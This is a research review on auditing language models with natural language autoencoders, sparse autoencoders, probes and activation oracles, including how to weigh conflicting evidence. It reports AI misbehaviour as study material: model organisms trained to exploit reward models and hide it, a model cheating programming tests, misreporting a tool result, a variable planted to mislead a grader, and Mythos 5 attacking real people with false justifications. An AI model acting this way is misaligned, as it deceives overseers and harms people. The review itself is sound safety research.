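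The steering also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. If the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into a vector that acts like a penalty, steering might work even when the original description was partly wrong. Running the same edit on descriptions of unrelated activations would help show whether steering depends on an accurate description.

The results are also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce the even-number behavior through Anthropic's public interface. In the couplet experiment, replacing Opus 4.6's whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on the rhyme, but the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer that earlier research had linked to planning the rhyme.

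### Rewarding true claims

Choosing the best of several descriptions doesn't help much. When Dingeto had an outside judge pick the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but an independent audit found no improvement, apparently because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

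Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success by rewarding truth directly. They worked with NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had already completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning. For 50 more steps, Claude Opus 4.8 gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the reward became

−‖h − R(z)‖² + β(s − 5)/4

The constant β was large enough that the accuracy term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The NLAs' claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but the NLAs got worse at describing concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Bazzani and Mossing saw no other meaningful decline.

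Applying such a reward throughout training worked badly because it made the descriptions vague. One text described a Korean language event with gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with continuous supervision wrote of a "likely university setting". The vaguer description is safer, but an auditor learns less from it. The 50-step version increased vagueness only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

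The accuracy reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text or its likely continuations. The judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalize statements about the model's inner state. Better accuracy about the text might carry over to those statements, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

### Does reinforcement learning make NLAs less truthful?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in the August experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of true claims from the ordinary NLA fell from 21% to 7.6%. The August experiment used a much smaller model than Claude Opus 4.6, only 20,000 training documents and a different judge, any of which could explain the difference. Nobody has yet applied the same judge and texts to both NLAs throughout training.

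Measures of usefulness can't establish that an explanation is true, because a description can reveal something important and still contain many false details. But they do show that better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful to auditors. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on some of their auditing tests rose early in training, then fell while the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that the verbalizer may replace information that auditors want with information that improves reconstruction more.

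Reinforcement learning did not make an ordinary NLA's claims about the text more truthful in either study, even though the variance explained rose considerably in both. This is hard to explain if reconstruction is a good test of truth.

### Equal expressiveness, unequal truthfulness

The two NLAs in the August experiment had the same base model and amount of activation data, and both could write free text. They were equally expressive in nearly every respect, but one made eleven times as many true claims because its warm-start summaries were better. The NLAs that Bazzani and Mossing trained for another 50 steps also became more accurate without becoming less expressive.

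An NLA's accuracy also depends on the target model. Dingeto trained a Pythia-160M model to keep chosen words readable. A new NLA for that model was right about 44% of the words it stated, while an NLA trained the same way for an ordinary version of the model was right about 6%. Training the small story models similarly made their NLAs almost always accurate about the chosen content, and the private codes disappeared.

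The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had higher measured rates of truthfulness than the one for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, at 24% to 64% compared with 7.6%. This suggests that greater expressiveness doesn't always mean less truthfulness, although the comparison is rough because the texts and judges differed.

An auditor who knew only the sizes and reconstruction scores of the two NLAs in the August experiment would have trusted them about equally. The auditor would probably have found the difference by checking a few dozen of their claims against known texts.

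## Do expressive methods find things that simple ones miss?

An NLA that gets many details wrong can still be worth running if it reveals things that more reliable tools miss. Researchers test this on model organisms and on ordinary models, which may have learned information that doesn't appear in their outputs. Most of these tests compare verbalizers, SAEs and methods that don't use the model's internals. They rarely include linear probes, because someone has to name a property before a probe can be used to detect it.

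### A model that exploits its graders

Companies train chat assistants partly with a reward model, which scores responses roughly as human raters would. Reward models have flaws that an assistant can learn to exploit. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to do this.

The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why. The model also picked up habits that this further training had not rewarded.

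Four teams audited the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it, using SAEs, prompts meant to provoke odd behavior, and searches of the training data. In a later version with AI agents as auditors, an SAE helped only if its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE is mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating data. If so, it would help little when no particular document caused the problem.

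They therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text, both at a layer just before the model's midpoint. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model using various combinations of tools. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model knew its habits were documented flaws of reward models, and listing the habits was not enough.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA described the habits as known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study.

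This is good evidence that an expressive tool can find something a simpler one misses, but the agent still failed about six times out of seven. Repeating the audit ten times would produce at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰) if each run independently had a 13% chance of success, but the auditor would then have to work out which reports to believe.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of free text, because only the NLA started as a copy of the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would start the NLA the same way in a real audit, and they think NLA training draws out what the model had learned about the Oxford study.

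The benefit was also narrow. Agents with NLAs did not find significantly more habits than agents without them. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not help.

The choice of layer mattered too. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias near the midpoint, so the researchers knew to look there. The NLAs they evaluated on ordinary Claude models all used the two-thirds layer, and an auditor who did the same here would have missed the motive.

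### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

One model organism can't show how well a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some versions on documents about the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

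An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools needed no access to activations. One had a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the audited model write the user's messages, and the success rate with it was 53.2%.

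Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate hardly changed on models that had learned from demonstrations. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average.

Activation oracles were among the best of the interpretability tools, while SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. For example, when one model was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But two methods that did not use the model's activations each found it in 15 runs.

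In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write the users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool's output contains useful evidence but the agent doesn't benefit from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, a technique meant to make models more honest led them to falsely confess to misbehavior, and the agent wasted its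 effort on false leads.

A tool can therefore have good coverage on its own and still add little to an audit. This is a particular problem for verbalizers, because their long, partly false descriptions give the agent more to sort through. A better agent might get more from the same output, so these results don't set a limit on what the tools can contribute.

### Why hidden behaviors can be too easy to find

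Tests on model organisms may make every tool look better than it is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had received extra training on a single subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the activations at each of the first five positions:

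δⱼ = average of (h_trained,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

This simple average often revealed the subject of the extra training. Adding it to the cake model's activations made the model write about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for at most 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The first agent described the training in detail for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

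The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers mixed this single-subject data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

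Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the training method affects how easily tools can find a model's quirk. They gave small models one of three quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained several versions of each using different methods, and adjusted the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often. Even so, activation oracles and other tools found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others.

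Quirks were often harder to find when they were built into a model's normal training, and usually harder still when the model had learned them by imitating another model's responses. A high success rate may therefore reflect how researchers trained the model organism as much as how good the tool is. Traces that are easy to find can't by themselves explain why the NLA beat the SAE in the reward-bias game, since both were used on the same model. But they make it doubtful that the NLA would succeed 12% to 15% of the time with a motive that had developed naturally.

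### Information that a model doesn't report

In one set of tests, Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that Qwen3-8B might use to predict text but had probably not learned to state when asked, rather than for planted behaviors. The tests covered the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the period in which a book excerpt was written, and a blogger's age group. The researchers removed documents that gave the answer away.

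For each answer, Qwen3-8B was prompted with 32 different wordings of the question. It received either the document or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight random positions in the document. With almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read the descriptions, even though the document contains all the evidence and the descriptions contain many errors. The descriptions seem to express something that Qwen3-8B could not report directly.

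Another possible explanation is that the verbalizer learned to draw conclusions about authors that Qwen3-8B doesn't draw itself. It may have learned this from the summaries used in the NLA's warm start, which were written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. The activations must still have contained the evidence, but the test doesn't show which model interpreted it. The test also compares descriptions with documents, not with linear probes. Since the answers fall into a few known categories, an auditor with labeled essays could train a probe for native language, and it might do as well.

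The advantage also depends on which model is reading. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the document alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. These particular facts are therefore not hidden from an auditor who can use a stronger model.

A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, which makes the suspicion harder to detect from its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any of the NLA's descriptions referred to an evaluation. On a test of destructive behavior while coding, this flagged 16% of responses, although Claude never mentioned being tested. It flagged 26% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

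Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tried to change it. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate of flagged responses. The rate rose when they added a vector linked to being tested and fell when they subtracted it. These results suggest that the NLA responds to real differences in the activations. But adding the vector may have put the idea of a test into the activations for the NLA to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also accept that a linear probe might detect the same suspicion, now that researchers know to look for it.

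### Reasoning that never appears in the output

A verbalizer would be especially useful if it could reveal reasoning that a model does within one forward pass (a single run through its layers to produce the next token), because that reasoning leaves no written steps to check. In July 2026, researchers tested the released NLAs for three open models on about 900 competition math problems. The models had to answer immediately, and the NLAs described the activation just before the answer.

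The results were weak. Gemma 3 27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. In 76% of these cases, the NLA's descriptions contained some hint of how the model might have reached the answer, but they resembled a coherent line of reasoning in only 16%. For the 78 wrong answers, the figures were 14% and about 1%. The NLA for Llama-3.3-70B did about as well, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse.

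Even the better descriptions may contain invented reasoning, because a verbalizer that recovers the problem and predicts the answer can make up a method that connects them. In one test, another language model wrote fake descriptions from the problem statement alone, and the best of ten fakes rebuilt the activation as well as the real description did. The models may also have done little reasoning on these problems, leaving little for an NLA to find.

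Coverage may also depend partly on when training stops. On some tests, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs improved early in training and then got worse. One of these is their math test, which checks whether a description mentions a plausible solution method.

### Predicting what would change a behavior

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help auditors find the cause of misbehavior that nobody planted in the model. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt and measures what changes.

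In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Judging by its input names, randomNum(10, 2) should stay below 10, but it can return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names were evidently the cause.

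To test the tools, the researchers gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. Edits counted as substantial if they had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points. The others had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the AUROCs for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

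| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. Longer searches and better instructions did not help. Tests on Qwen3-8B gave the same result.

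The tools did sometimes provide useful evidence. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit reminded Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder wouldn't help.

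In another case, the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, copying it from the default settings of an unrelated tool. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

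Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools do better on model organisms because a planted secret often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part mattered.

They also question how much NLAs add as a source of ideas. They described four behaviors from the original NLA paper, including the unexpected Russian replies and the planned rhyme, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behavior, each model's first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause in at least 60% of attempts. They already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an auditor should compare an NLA's suggestion with what a language model can guess without it.

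CHIVE covers mostly simple behaviors and only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, so it doesn't test everything an auditor might want to know. A verbalizer could detect that a model is hiding something even if it couldn't predict the effect of an edit. But in a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that reports about a model's beliefs often imply causes too. For example, if a model broke a rule because it thought it had permission, it should stop when told it doesn't have permission.

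### What a verbalizer may be unable to put into words

A verbalizer may be unable to describe some of the information a model holds, even though free text can express a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior when a certain trigger appears in its input. The model may respond to the trigger without being able to name it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model might be unable to name it too, even if other methods could detect the trigger in the activations.

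The training reward may not correct this. If information about the trigger accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, an NLA that leaves it out loses at most 0.01 in variance explained. The NLAs for Claude models leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so an NLA could omit the trigger and still get a good score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the worry speculative and say that it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far, though they might not notice if an audit missed such a trigger.

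The compute that NLAs need also limits how much text they can cover. Their descriptions are so long that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses as showing awareness of the test than Claude's own words did, apparently because the 50 random tokens it described missed the short passages where Claude mentioned the test. Linear probes and SAEs need less compute, so researchers can run them on far more tokens.

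Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing which token positions to read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that on three of four datasets, only 1% to 30% of positions produced a description of the threat under investigation. A simple rule based on the conversation's structure could pick out the best 5% of positions, and on three datasets, reading only those kept about 96% of the success rate of reading every position. The auditor still needs examples of similar threats to learn which positions are best.

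The table lists the main findings and failures for each method.

| Method | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Secret words inside oracles that failed to name them | Any property that nobody had named and labeled |
| SAE | Single habits in the reward-bias game; bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs | The motive behind the habits; favoritism toward Anthropic researchers |
| Activation oracle | Bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs | Favoritism toward Anthropic researchers; which prompt edits would matter |
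| NLA | The reward-bias motive in 12% to 15% of runs; authors' native languages; signs that a model suspected a test | The motive when trained at a later layer; most reasoning within one forward pass; which prompt edits would matter |
| Average activation difference | The subject of narrow training for 91% of models | The subject after mixing in equal amounts of ordinary text |
| Prompting without activations | Bias against AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs; favoritism toward Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 | The reward-bias motive in over 97% of runs without training data |

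## How should an auditor weigh findings that conflict?

Tools that find and miss different things will sometimes disagree about the same model. A verbalizer may describe a hidden trait that a probe fails to detect, or a probe may flag something that a verbalizer's output omits. Working out how much each result should change the auditor's estimate is better than always believing the simpler tool, because that policy goes wrong whenever the simpler tool has the worse error rates.

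### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares how likely a report is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(report | true) / P(report | false)

For a tool that detects a trait, this is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. A report with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, because it is equally likely either way. To use the ratio, the auditor converts the initial probability into odds (5% is 1 to 19) and multiplies:

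odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain hidden trait, and checks for it with a verbalizer and a probe. A tool is "silent" if it doesn't report the trait, and silence also has a likelihood ratio.

| | Reports the trait when present | Reports the trait when absent | Ratio for a report | Ratio for silence |
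|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | 60% | 20% | 60/20 = 3 | 40/80 = 0.50 |
| Probe | 50% | 1% | 50/1 = 50 | 50/99 ≈ 0.51 |

If the verbalizer reports the trait and the probe does not, the odds that the trait is present are 1/19 × 3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.08, a probability of about 7%. If the probe reports it and the verbalizer does not, the odds are 1/19 × 50 × 0.50 ≈ 1.3, a probability of about 57%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the trait. Only the verbalizer reports the trait in 15 of those models and in 188 without it. Only the probe reports it in 10 models with the trait and about 8 without it. The verbalizer detects the trait more often, but the probe's report is stronger evidence because the probe rarely gives a false alarm.

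The probe keeps that advantage only while its false positive rate stays low. Suppose the audited conversations differ from the ones used to measure the probe's errors, and its false positive rate on them is 20%. Probes can do even worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. If the detection rate stays at 50%, the probe's ratio falls to 2.5, below the verbalizer's 3. A report from the probe alone then gives a probability of about 6%, compared with about 9% for a report from the verbalizer alone.

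Auditors who start with different probabilities can still agree on the ratios. An auditor who initially gave the trait a 20% chance would reach a different final probability, but would have the same reasons for trusting one report over the other.

### Conflicts that aren't conflicts

Two tools can disagree because they read different parts of the model. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B named six secret words, including "snow" and "moon", more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. If a probe at layer 12 detects such a word and the NLA at layer 24 doesn't mention it, both may be working properly.

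Position in the text matters in the same way. In tests, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. When the model had made up a fact, however, descriptions from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention it. An auditor who reads descriptions of a few random tokens therefore has a fair chance of finding information that is spread through a passage, but will probably miss information concentrated in one place.

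The tools may also be measuring different things. A probe for test-like prompts and a verbalizer's output that the model "suspects a test" can disagree without either being wrong, because a prompt can resemble a test without the model inferring that it is one.

### When the ratios can't be multiplied

The invented example multiplied the two tools' ratios. This is valid only if their results are independent both among models that have the trait and among models that don't. Otherwise, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

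ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × P(B | A, true) / P(B | A, false)

Suppose the auditor uses two verbalizers, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. If their errors were independent, two matching reports would have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 and raise a 5% probability to 32%. But if the second verbalizer repeats 70% of the first's false reports and agrees with 80% of its correct ones, the second report adds a factor of only 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14. The probability then rises to 15%, hardly more than the 14% from a single verbalizer.

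Tools can share errors in several ways. A probe and an SAE at the same layer read the same activations, so a novelist's request for a lying character may cause both to falsely flag deception. Shared training data can also cause shared errors. If one language model labels the examples for a probe and writes the summaries that a verbalizer is first trained on, its mistakes can end up in both.

It is harder to notice when findings share a judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude models to write the initial summaries, judge the truth of the descriptions and grade the audit reports. The researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the model's verdicts matched theirs. Even so, if Claude models tend to rate the same kinds of explanation as plausible, the same mistake could pass several of these checks.

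Favoritism is a related risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a test in which the model graded transcripts of bad behavior. It was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude had produced them. The bias is small, but models can share blind spots without favoring each other.

Agreement between an NLA and an SAE is weaker support than it appears, because both tools use the same model's activations and SAE features tend to capture broader concepts than the NLA's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, but a feature for Korean history, for example, would support even a description that names the wrong Korean king.

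### What silence is worth

If a tool has a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, its silence has a ratio of

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

When an audit has a low detection rate, finding nothing barely changes the odds that a hidden motive exists. In the auditing game, agents with an NLA but no training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. If a similar audit had a detection rate of 13% and a false positive rate of 1%, finding nothing would lower a 5% probability of a hidden motive only to 4.4%. With a detection rate of 95%, the same result would lower it to about 0.3%.

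An auditor can't count an SAE's null result as evidence against a verbalizer's finding without knowing how often the SAE detects this kind of thing when it is present. That detection rate has to come from comparable cases, because a tool that usually finds planted secrets in narrowly trained models may detect a motive that developed in ordinary training much less often.

### Prompted and unprompted statements

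An unprompted statement counts for more than an answer to a question, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue, because asking, for example, whether the target model represents a user as a Russian speaker already suggests an answer.

A leading question raises the chance of a false "yes", which lowers the likelihood ratio of that answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an oracle answers "yes" in 90% of true cases and 45% of false ones, while an NLA mentions Russian in 40% of true cases and 1% of false ones.

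| | Ratio for "Russian" | Ratio for "no" or no mention |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, asked directly | 2 | 0.18 |
| NLA, not asked | 40 | 0.61 |

The unprompted mention is much stronger evidence than the prompted "yes". But the oracle's "no" is stronger evidence than the NLA's failure to mention Russian, because an NLA leaves out most of what it could include. Direct questions are therefore more useful for ruling out a hypothesis, as long as the oracle doesn't answer "no" to everything.

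When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. They found such fabrications harder to recognize than an NLA's, because an oracle can build its answer around the question.

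An auditor can also turn unprompted evidence into prompted evidence by searching it. If each description has a 1% chance of mentioning Russian by mistake, 200 independent descriptions will include at least one such mention 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Searching them all for "Russian" and quoting the one match is in effect asking a leading question. Comparing the number of mentions with the number for other languages avoids this problem.

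Asking the target model directly can also mislead an auditor, because the model can reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached when it acted, and it may not answer honestly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. Its answers therefore didn't reliably reflect the reasoning behind its actions.

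### A tool result that Claude ignored

In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers checked an NLA's descriptions by other means in several cases. In the arithmetic case, they rigged a code tool, which returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The system prompt described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told Claude to report results accurately.

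Some of the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, while others referred to deception and to an incorrect result. The latter appeared only at the token where Claude gave the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

They tested the first explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything. Both the earlier result and the tool's 492 influenced Claude's final answer, but the earlier result influenced it more.

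The graph is fairly independent evidence because it doesn't use the verbalizer. It also covers influence on the output as well as the content of the activations. But it still depends on the SAE's labels, and a gradient only estimates what a change would do. Removing the "ends with 91" features and checking whether Claude then answers 492 would be a more direct test.

The graph helps explain where 491 came from, but not why Claude failed to mention the discrepancy. The evidence on that point, the position of the references to deception, is much weaker.

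### English prompts, Russian replies

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and two findings suggest that one obvious possible cause, the word "vodka" in the prompt, was not responsible. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions consistently mentioned the language Claude eventually used, well before Claude wrote any of it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

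The strongest support came from the training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses. They existed before the NLA, so an error by the verbalizer or a judge couldn't have produced them. How strongly they support the hypothesis depends on how likely a search for such examples would be to succeed if the hypothesis were false. Large training sets contain many kinds of errors, so a search for a vaguely described one will often find something. This hypothesis predicted a specific mismatch, which makes a chance match less likely.

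The data support the explanation of how the behavior arose better than the claim that Claude believed the user was Russian. A model could learn to answer certain kinds of English in Russian without representing anything about the user's native language. Retraining without the faulty examples would show whether they caused the switch to Russian, but not whether Claude held that belief.

### Suspicions that Claude didn't voice

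Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't measure the NLA's detection rate or false positive rate for Claude's belief that it was being tested, because that belief can't be observed. Instead, they checked whether three manipulations that should affect the belief changed the share of responses the NLA flagged.

| Manipulation | Result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 16 evaluations with real use | More than 5% of responses flagged on 10 evaluations; 2 of 50 transcripts flagged in a sample of real use | The verbalizer recognizes text that looks like a test |
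| Rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | Share flagged was equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise | The same |
| Add or subtract a vector linked to being tested, on 6 evaluations | Share flagged rose or fell as expected on all 6 | The verbalizer detects the vector, whatever Claude believes |

On seven of the ten evaluations with more than 5% flagged, Claude never mentioned being tested. The NLA therefore provided information that Claude's words did not. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader could recognize references to testing, but not that those references were true of Claude.

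The 2 transcripts flagged out of 50 came from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation where the NLA flags 6% of responses is therefore not clearly above the floor, while SWE-bench Verified, at 26%, is.

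Dividing 26% by 4% gives a likelihood ratio of 6.5 for the hypothesis that a transcript comes from an evaluation, but the researchers already knew which transcripts did. The ratio for the hypothesis that Claude believes it is being tested could be higher or lower.

The table's last column shows why none of the three results settles the matter alone. If two explanations predict a result equally well, observing it doesn't favor either one. Together the results are stronger evidence, because recognizing test-like text doesn't easily explain why subtracting a vector changed the NLA's descriptions when the prompts stayed the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure rises and falls with Claude's belief that it is being tested, but that a rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude believes this 20% of the time. They therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

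The findings conflict on the blackmail test, the only evaluation on which Claude mentioned a test in more than 5% of its responses. The NLA flagged fewer responses than the number in which Claude mentioned a test, probably because its 50 random tokens missed Claude's remarks. If a response has 3,000 tokens and the remark takes up 20 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 72% of the time.

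Claude's words are better evidence in this case. A model will rarely write that a scenario looks like a test unless it represents that idea in some way, whereas an NLA that reads so few tokens can easily miss it. But reading more tokens might not fully resolve the conflict, since even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. The relationship between the two measures is left for future work.

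### What recent system cards accept as evidence

When Anthropic released its work on NLAs in May 2026, it advised reading their descriptions for themes instead of single claims. It also wrote that it tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used to audit Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to identify features with a causal effect, including "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". They also used an NLA. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros but used one anyway, and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader.

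The script alone shows that the variable is false. The NLA adds only the motive, which a person reading the script might well guess too. The description's likelihood ratio therefore depends on how often the NLA would describe an honest mistake as a trick.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes a more automated process:

1. Behavioral monitoring flags transcripts as concerning.
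2. An investigator based on Claude reads them with an NLA and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote or goes beyond it.
3. Claude groups the findings into patterns of behavior, and people review the groups.
4. Each behavior gets a rating from one to five for how informative the internal state is about the model's motivations.

The patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model considered important, acting as if a hidden grader were checking its work, and deciding on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. In one example, the model behaved well while talking with an emotionally dependent user over many simulated months. At several positions, the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise, although the text never mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario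 was a role-play or a consistency test, which gives those descriptions some support from outside the NLA.

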